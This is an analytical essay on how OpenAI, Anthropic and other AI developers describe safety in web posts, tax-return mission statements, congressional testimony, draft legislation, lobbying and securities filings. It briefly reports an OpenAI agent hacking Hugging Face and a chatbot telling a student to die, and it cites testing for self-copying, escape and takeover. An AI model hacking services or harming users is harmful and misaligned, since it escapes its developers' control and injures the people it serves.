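Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, followed the language over time, but only for OpenAI. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of its website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and compared them with 180 research publications.

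They first built a library of 75 concepts by grouping related words, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" all counted as one concept. A program then stripped out punctuation and common words, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and counted each concept by year. The table gives some of the counts for the website. The last column multiplies the 2025 figures by 12/7 to project them to a full year.

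| Concept | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to July | 2025 projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 | 552 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 | 341 |
| Responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 | 63 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 | 31 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

With the second method, the researchers looked for themes they had not chosen in advance. They extracted common two-word and three-word phrases and used a language model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program then grouped similar phrases, without a preset number of groups. The researchers read each group and named it, for example "Governance & Responsible Practices". The groups overlapped heavily on the website, with safety near the centre, but were more distinct in the research publications.

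Counting words without looking at the phrases they appear in can also mislead. The word "policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, more than in any later year, but most of the mentions came from technical phrases such as "policy gradient" rather than from discussion of government policy. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule by which a system picks its next action. Counts of "safe" have the same problem to a lesser degree. The word reached 121 mentions in 2019, the year OpenAI released a set of training environments called Safety Gym.

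Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics. Their counts support only part of this. OpenAI clearly prefers "safety", but it never used "ethics" more than twice a year before 2024, so there was little to absorb. The count reached a high of seven in 2024, partly because OpenAI appointed a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber contained the word.

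The study also finds "significant ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to protect a reputation without accepting any real constraint. A company that hardly ever mentions ethics is an odd example of this, though safety talk may now serve the same purpose. An accusation of washing requires comparing a company's words with its conduct, and neither this study nor the one by De and colleagues examined conduct.

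### The missing denominator

The number of "safe" words rose about sixfold in 2023, from 64 to 384, and then nearly doubled to 687 in 2024. OpenAI probably published more overall too, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a company with a hugely popular product has more to announce. If it published six times as many words in 2023 as in 2022, safety took up the same share of its writing as before. The fall in 2025 is also smaller than it looks, because the projected full-year total of 552 is much closer to 687.

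The standard correction is to divide by volume:

rate per 10,000 words = 10,000 × mentions ÷ total words published.

Wilfley and colleagues do not report the number of words or articles for each year, so nobody can calculate the rate from their paper. They released their code, so another researcher could collect the articles again and supply the totals.

A doubling in the rate of mentions per 10,000 words seems a reasonable minimum for calling the change a shift. A rise of 25 to 40 percent would mean little, because mentions bunch together, and a single long post with 30 of them would have increased the 2022 total by almost half. Compared with 2022, the rate at least doubled in 2023 only if OpenAI published no more than three times as many words, and in 2024 only if it published no more than about 5.4 times as many.

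The published table shows that in 2022 OpenAI used "alignment", the technical term for getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, almost as often as "safe" (57 times against 64). In 2024 it used "alignment" 40 times and "safe" 687 times. More writing of the same kind would have raised both counts, so greater volume alone can't explain the shift. OpenAI may have started to describe the same work differently, or its site may have carried more product announcements and fewer research posts, which would require no change in anyone's attitude to danger.

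The same paper also counts the news articles that OpenAI tags "Safety". There were 2 in 2022, 13 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, mentions of safety rose while tagged articles fell. In 2025, mentions were running below the previous year's pace and tagged articles well above it. Neither measure is obviously better. OpenAI also changes its tags after publication. It first filed a 2023 article on its plans for advanced AI under "Safety & Alignment", and later under "Safety" alone.

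Length also matters when comparing audiences, because a longer document has more chances to contain any given word. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of "ethics" in 17.2% of OpenAI's research publications but only 3.8% of its web articles, and inferred that OpenAI uses the word more when writing for academics. That is plausible, especially as outside co-authors worked on two of the three publications that used it most. But if OpenAI used the word at the same rate in both and mentions were scattered at random, publications about five times as long as the web articles would produce the whole gap.

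Because the counts are yearly, even a proper rate couldn't show which event, if any, changed how OpenAI wrote. In 2023 alone, OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman testified to the Senate, the FTC began investigating the company, and its board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

### OpenAI's mission statement

Mission statements avoid the volume problem. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must describe their mission every year in a public tax return. The question and the main reader are the same each year, and an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024 and pointed out that the tax authority can use such answers to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

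| Tax year | Wording on safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version; includes a wish to share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Drops the sentence on openness |
| 2020 | Same | Humanity "as a whole" becomes humanity |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence" |
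| 2022–2023 | Same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Minor edits |
| 2024 | None | Drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and the aim of spreading benefits evenly |

The 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement appears in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which carries Altman's name and the date 17 November 2025. OpenAI cut the statement from about 60 words to 13: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

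OpenAI's wording on safety became slightly stronger twice, in 2021 and 2022, before it disappeared from the mission statement. The statement had included "safe" from the start, but OpenAI added "safely" only in the return for 2022. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reported that every filing before the deletion had contained "safely". Its title is also wrong about the number of changes, since there were six versions and therefore five changes.

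Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University and drew attention to the deletion, believes that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. The timing is consistent with his view, since OpenAI had agreed in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a more conventional for-profit company. The new statement also dropped the old promise about financial return, along with the mention of safety. Ebrahim also cites a report by the news site Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, so his evidence covers the company's conduct as well as its wording.

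The restructuring also suggests a more mundane explanation. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured. Once the company had shareholders expecting a return, it could hardly keep describing itself as unconstrained by the need for one. That explains why it dropped the financial phrase, but not why it dropped "safely", which it could have kept. However, OpenAI replaced the whole statement instead of editing it, and the new sentence, which had been in its charter since 2018, didn't include "safely".

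Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AI and share the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal," the company wrote. Gioino presents this as an explanation of the deletion, but it reads more like a description of the earlier rewording, when OpenAI adopted the charter sentence. It also doesn't address Ebrahim's criticism.

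The rest of the tax return complicates his reading, because OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its list of the year's accomplishments and described the work of its safety committee there. The October agreement went further. According to Ebrahim, it gave a committee of the nonprofit's board powers that could include halting a release, and required the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission, not money, in safety and security decisions. OpenAI therefore took on more specific safety obligations a few weeks before it signed a mission statement without the word "safely", so anyone who tracked only the mission statement would have recorded a retreat from safety.

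Ebrahim's best argument, which draws on both documents, is that a board that must consider only the mission when it decides about safety has less to go on if the mission doesn't mention safety. He adds that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. This objection holds whatever the motive for the deletion was. The next few years can test it, because if he is right, the committee will rarely or never stop a product that the company wants to sell.

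The absence of the word "safe" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return is weak evidence that its priorities changed. Anthropic isn't a nonprofit and files no such return, but Willison found its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. That statement of purpose doesn't include the word "safe" either, and few people would conclude that Anthropic's founders did not care about safety.

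The cause of the deletion is also hard to isolate because, that same autumn, OpenAI was restructuring, seeking investment and defending itself against lawsuits over users' deaths. A lawyer worried about those lawsuits might well have preferred a mission statement that a plaintiff couldn't quote, but no public evidence shows that this concern influenced the deletion.

### Comparisons between companies

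*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both are personal essays for a general public, published within weeks of each other, so they are easier to compare than, say, a shareholder letter and a technical post. The paper finds that they differ in style but share a rhetorical structure. This is some evidence that Anthropic's public voice is not entirely distinctive, though two essays by two people can't establish how either company writes in general.

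Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* covers Meta as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Samadi read eight documents that accompanied model releases, together with the companies' governance frameworks, to examine how test results turn into a public judgement that a model is safe. The better documents let a reader reconstruct what the company tested, what threshold it applied, which precautions followed, what risk remained and why it released the model. Samadi's approach is close to measuring specificity, and it is more informative than counting the word "safe". However, the companies keep much of the decisive evidence internal, so a reader can follow the reasoning but not check it. None of these studies covers xAI, the developer of Grok.

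The LessWrong post *How much of AI labs research is safety* measures the share of each lab's publications that are about safety, so publishing more does not by itself raise a lab's score. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind, and a language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. But titles can be misleading, and the sample depends heavily on what counts as a publication. Wilfley and colleagues found 424 articles on OpenAI's site over nearly the same years, about seven times the 59 counted here.

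In June 2026, the Financial Times published an analysis of official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives since the start of the year. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI. The gap is too large for one long essay to explain, but its meaning depends on which words were counted. Digital Today describes the categories as risk, regulation and safety, and including "safety" would change what the list measures. Either version mixes claims about danger with positions on regulation, so a company could score highly by campaigning against new rules.

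The newspaper made its count because the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June. Anthropic suspended access to them. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The published figures pool the whole year to date, so they can't be used to compare Anthropic's wording in the weeks before and after 12 June. None of the other studies of blog posts and essays makes such a comparison either. *Silent Revision* (2026) comes closer by measuring undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

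The critics whom Ars Technica describes think instead that Anthropic's repeated warnings, especially about Mythos, helped bring about the ban. If they are right, a company's language can help cause a pressure event, so a researcher can't treat the event as external and then look for a change in the language. A third possibility is that Anthropic's warnings and the government's order were both reactions to what the two models could do, since Chatham House notes that the models had prompted security concerns.

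## Testimony, policy comments and lobbying

Companies also describe AI's dangers to legislators and officials, usually while asking them for something. Transcripts are more useful here than word counts, because a witness can say "safety" as often when opposing a licensing agency as when proposing one, and transcripts record the question along with the answer.

### Altman on approval before release

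Sam Altman first testified to Congress in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked him which rules he would adopt. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit the results. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

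Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he made a softer request, asking the government to "consider" a mix of "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is the weaker of the two because a company can register a model without waiting for permission.

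Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying before the same senators, instead resisted a new agency and asked for "precision regulation". In *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, O'Brien (2023) explains this as rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Cruz's question was leading and covered only government approval. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, therefore overstates the answer by summarising it as opposition to any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough,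 Altman said it wasn't and that "some policy is good". But he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works".

Altman's 2025 testimony differed from his 2023 testimony partly in emphasis. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that Altman had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023, and found it notably absent in 2025. The 2025 hearing was about beating China, which would explain some of that difference. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), did include a short passage on safety, in which he said that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly" for weaknesses, but the statement proposed no regulation and focused on data centres and energy.

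Altman's view of approval before release changed. In 2023 he wanted to reserve licences for systems approaching AGI. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which by his earlier reasoning strengthened the case for licensing. Microsoft moved in the same direction. Its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman at the 2025 hearing and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", although Microsoft's May 2023 policy blueprint had proposed licences for highly capable models. Neither man took a legal risk by changing his mind, because a position on licensing is an opinion.

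In June 2026 Altman returned to Washington, this time for private meetings. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* relies on people familiar with his message, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript. By their account, he urged Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing AI models, and to reject any requirement that the government approve models before release. Trump had just signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing, and Altman wanted the testing to stay voluntary.

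That same month, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. The two requests are compatible. OpenAI had already called for an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment in May 2023, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Altman has therefore been more consistent in supporting an international body, which would take years of diplomacy to create, than a US body that Congress could create with a single law.

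On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). This was a change from 2025, when he had asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But a company can slow down and admit evaluators without government approval, so he could make both commitments and still hold the position he had taken to Congress in June.

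| Date | Government approval before release | Testing | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | For, above a capability threshold | Compulsory tests and independent audits | For an international authority that could restrict deployment |
| May 2025 | Against | Wary of early government standards | Against rules that slow American companies |
| June 2026 | Against | Publicly funded and voluntary | For an international body that could slow development |
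| September 2026 | No change announced | Access for outside evaluators | For |

### Anthropic, from disclosure to blocking powers

Anthropic came to support stricter regulation while Altman was backing away from licensing. The first major test of Anthropic's position was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophe. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to letting the state penalise a developer for poor precautions before any harm occurred, arguing in part that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The legislature made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such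 rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill.

In 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and in September it endorsed SB 53. This was consistent with its earlier objection, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and lets developers set their own danger thresholds.

Anthropic's position changed in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency had been the right approach while it was unclear what form the risks would take, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. He wanted to regulate AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of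 control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks".

Anthropic was now asking for intervention before harm occurs, the kind it had resisted in 2024. Amodei's explanation is more believable than Altman's remark about learning how the world works, because Anthropic had already given uncertainty about the risks and remedies as its reason for caution in its 2024 letters. On its own, an essay written afterwards would be poor evidence of earlier motives.

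In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Critics objected that technology companies were dictating acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

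Anthropic's draft used nearly the same numbers as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In SB 53 they determine which dangers a developer must assess and disclose, but in the draft they limit what the government may do. The draft also required officials to convince a court that the catastrophe was imminent. Under the FAA's system, the manufacturer must show that an aircraft design is safe before passengers board. The draft put the burden of proof on the government instead, which makes it much weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

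Anthropic told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", and that it would rewrite a passage overriding some state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". A developer's public proposal can rarely be compared with the legal text it offers legislators in private. In this case the private text would have required less, possibly because the company drafted what it thought a Republican Congress would pass.

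Anthropic's public position then became stricter again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block dangerous training as well as releases. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The essay appeared a month after the leak and could be a response to the criticism, or Amodei may simply ask for more in his essays than the company's lobbyists do.

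### The summer before the slowdown

By September 2026, the companies had new evidence of danger and new political reasons to talk about it. News broke in July that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", NDTV reported. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

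Political pressure grew over the same weeks. On 10 August Vermont senator Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that their companies were "losing control" of the technology. On 3 September *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the sponsors of three state AI laws, called the recent incidents a "warning shot". An Anthropic employee then resigned publicly and warned of disaster.

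On 11 September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026, summarising a Bloomberg report). Amodei's essay appeared the next day, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Chatbot subscribers soon sued over the statements.

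Amodei's warning was unusually specific. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Outsiders can check whether a takeover happens in that window, from March to September 2027, but if none does, that would not refute the claim, which was only about what could happen. Altman's stated reason was more political. He said the shift to safety would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In Suchman's terms, he was defending the industry's moral legitimacy.

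Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different view on the day the employees published their statement, arguing that wide access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Dawn Song, a Meta vice president of AI research, nevertheless signed the employees' statement. The views of senior staff may therefore not reflect their company's policy, and this also applies to the OpenAI researchers who, Altman told reporters, had helped to shape the statement.

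### Lobbying and political money

Lobbying budgets indicate how much companies care about legislation but reveal little about what they want from it. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. American disclosure forms name the bills lobbyists discussed but don't require lobbyists to state which side they took.

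In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials, in a paper that TIME magazine obtained the following year, that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk system" under the planned AI Act. Reporters contrasted this with Altman's public calls for regulation. But he told Senator Hirono something similar about the models of the time, so the paper is better evidence of a difference in emphasis than of a contradiction.

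Political donations make the divisions clearer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes strict state regulation and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups to resist state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals.

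Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation does not prove that OpenAI's public support for regulation was insincere. But Altman's 2023 testimony would have misled anyone who used it to predict how OpenAI's leaders would use their political influence. Anthropic's donation matches its public position and shows that the company wants regulation, but not whether its motive is public safety or commercial advantage.

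### What companies write to regulators

Federal agencies publish many of their plans and invite written comments. Critics of the industry worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 proposed regulations and requests for information from 10 federal agencies.

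The researchers started with 13,698 comments. They removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, attachments and mass mailings, leaving 2,664 comments. A language model then extracted the citations, and the researchers sorted the sources into types such as research articles, legal citations and government documents. When tested on a hand-labelled set, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and around four in five of its extractions were correct.

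Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter cited itself, but a small cluster of organisations produced over half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

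A study of written comments can't detect influence exerted in meetings, which is how Altman's June 2026 message reached legislators. The study's business category also covers far more than AI developers, and trade associations, which often speak for them, are a separate category. A company that reported its own test results without a reference might appear to have supplied no evidence. The study measures what commenters cited, but doesn't measure what they asked for or whether they got it. As Tran and colleagues note, other research has found that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while one analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

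*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing the content of proposals. It scores a policy on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Experts helped write the scoring rubrics, which the researchers checked against computational analysis of policy texts. The scores measure how strongly a policy emphasises each attribute and, by design, do not measure whether the policy is good or would work.

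Nobody appears to have applied the instrument to developers' testimony. It would probably show Altman's written statements moving from safety towards industrial policy between 2023 and 2025. That would measure the change of emphasis, but proposals to require licences and to abolish them could both score highly for safety, so a researcher would still have to read each text and code whether the company supported the rule.

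### Party, evidence or advantage

Altman reversed his position on licensing after the White House changed parties. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi guesses that he was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". This seems the best explanation for 2025. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe, which could have reassured him, but he did not give that as his reason, and he thought AGI was closer than before.

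The party in power explains Altman's position in September 2026 less well, because Trump was still president. But the administration had changed course. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about hacking had forced officials into "improvised regulation" twice that summer, over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Altman may have followed the administration's shift. Anthropic's record is harder to explain as following the administration, because the company opposed the ban on state laws and endorsed SB 53 while the administration was demanding deregulation.

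New evidence could explain Anthropic's change between 2024 and June 2026, and some of Altman's between June and September. But the same incidents alarmed both the companies and the politicians. OpenAI's statements would look much the same whether it changed its mind because its agent hacked Hugging Face or changed its statements because senators were angry about the hack.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", having accused Anthropic of the same thing in 2025. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of capture, a regulated industry has far more at stake in a rule than any one consumer does, so it works harder to shape the rule and often ends up with rules that protect established firms. Carvão and colleagues point out that this can happen without corruption, because officials may depend on the industry's expertise.

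A company can benefit from a rule that also applies to it if the rule imposes a fixed cost, because that cost takes a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. If every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue had to pay $5 million for an audit, the audit would cost about 1% of revenue for a developer just over the threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar accusation in September, saying that Amodei was arguing to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

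In October 2025, Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, that Anthropic had supported the exemption, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. It is less convincing about developers large enough to compete with Anthropic, or about those that publish downloadable models and could not easily recall one that the government had blocked.

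The capture theory also fits the companies' behaviour poorly. Altman opposed licensing in 2025, although it would have favoured OpenAI as an established firm. In September 2026 Anthropic's competitors endorsed a slowdown that, according to the theory, should have preserved Anthropic's lead. They could have supported it because a slowdown helps those behind to catch up, but if the theory predicts support from both leaders and laggards, it predicts very little. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, also sells Anthropic data-centre capacity. Meta, which has released many of its models openly, is the company whose opposition most clearly matches its commercial interest.

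Anthropic may have written its October draft more to protect itself than to attack rivals. A law requiring officials to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent would give the company a defence against orders like the June ban on foreign users of its newest models.

Several observations could help distinguish these explanations. If a company adapts its requests to the party in power, it should ask for less regulation in Republican Washington than in Democratic Sacramento or Albany during the same month. If it responds to evidence, its requests should be similar in all three, and its position should start to change when it learns of an incident privately, before the public does. California's investigation of OpenAI may eventually reveal the relevant dates for the Hugging Face hack. If a company wants to burden rivals, its support for a rule should weaken when its market position changes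 or an amendment shifts the cost onto it.

Amodei has now said publicly that the government should be able to block dangerous training. Anthropic's promised rewrite of its draft bill will be an early test of whether its legislative proposals match that position. If the new text lets officials block dangerous training without first proving an imminent catastrophe, the company will have asked for a law that could delay its own next model.

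## What companies tell investors in securities filings

On 26 October 2026, ten days after Politico published its draft bill, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document describing what investors would be buying in a sale of shares. False statements are riskier in a prospectus than in an essay or a meeting in Washington, so securities filings look like the best place to learn what developers believe about their own products.

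Prospectuses and annual reports contain risk factors, passages that warn investors of things that could harm the company. Lawyers include nearly every danger they can think of, because a company is much more likely to be liable for omitting a warning than for including an unnecessary one. A warning about the technology may therefore reflect an engineer's fear of it or only a lawyer's fear of lawsuits, and an investor reading it can't tell which.

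A warning is a poor sign that a developer is careful, because a careless one can copy it and gains legal protection by doing so. Statements about past events or current precautions are more informative, because false ones are expensive for the company. Omissions can also be informative, because warnings cost so little that a company that leaves out a danger probably doesn't expect it to lose shareholders much money.

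### Earlier research on litigation risk

In 1995 Congress protected American companies' forecasts from many shareholder suits if the companies added meaningful cautionary statements. A decade later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, required companies to disclose risk factors in their annual reports. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared the two periods in a 2016 article. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of shareholder suits listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. The differences narrowed after disclosure became mandatory, because companies at lower risk of suits improved their disclosures.

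Fear of lawsuits made this kind of language fuller and clearer, whereas in the signalling model it could make companies vague. Both results can hold because they concern different parts of safety language. The 1995 law rewarded companies for describing dangers, while suits over false statements punish them for specific claims about precautions. The same legal exposure could therefore lead a developer to write more about what might go wrong and less about what it does to prevent it.

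Compulsory warnings can also become less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives cybersecurity as an example. Researchers had found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, so the warnings were useful to investors. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks, and companies began to warn about hacking regardless of their exposure to it. Li, No and Wang reported in 2018 that the link between warnings and breaches had weakened.

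Companies increasingly warn investors about AI, even though the SEC has declined to adopt special rules for it. According to Conference Board figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025. The increase could mean that companies had noticed new dangers, or that their lawyers had imitated the warnings in other companies' filings.

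### Matching incidents to warnings

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They took incidents from three public databases, two that people curate directly and one that groups news reports. After removing duplicates and reports in which no harm occurred, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provided or used the systems involved. The filings were annual reports, quarterly reports and the short reports that companies file after significant events.

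The wording of incident reports rarely matches the warnings in filings, because a company writing a risk factor doesn't know what will go wrong. The researchers therefore sorted both incidents and warnings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. They matched an incident to a filing if the filing's risk factors mentioned that type of risk.

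Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in either filing.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the coding, following written instructions and supplying a quotation for every label. A person independently coded 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the model and the person was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages. A smaller Claude model recoded a tenth of the incidents, and its kappa with Opus 5.5 was 0.88 to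 0.90 on risk type but as low as 0.66 on which organisation had used the system. The checks against a person are more reassuring, because two models from one developer may make the same mistakes. But the 100 incidents were spread over 24 types, so the person checked only a handful of most types.

Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with an annual report in force beforehand and another periodic report afterwards. The researchers sorted these incidents into four categories.

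| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

For half of the incidents, then, the company had not warned of that kind of harm when the incident began and did not do so in its next report. This count is generous to the companies. Two coders checked 94 covered incidents and agreed that the matched passage described the harm in 89, but almost half of those 89 matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, companies had missed 26% of the incidents.

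### Harms that have no plaintiff

The average hides large differences between kinds of harm. System failures occur when an AI system breaks, makes an error or comes under attack. Social system harms are damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Representational harms are discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society in non-economic ways.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed, all years | Missed, earlier | Missed, recently |
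|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
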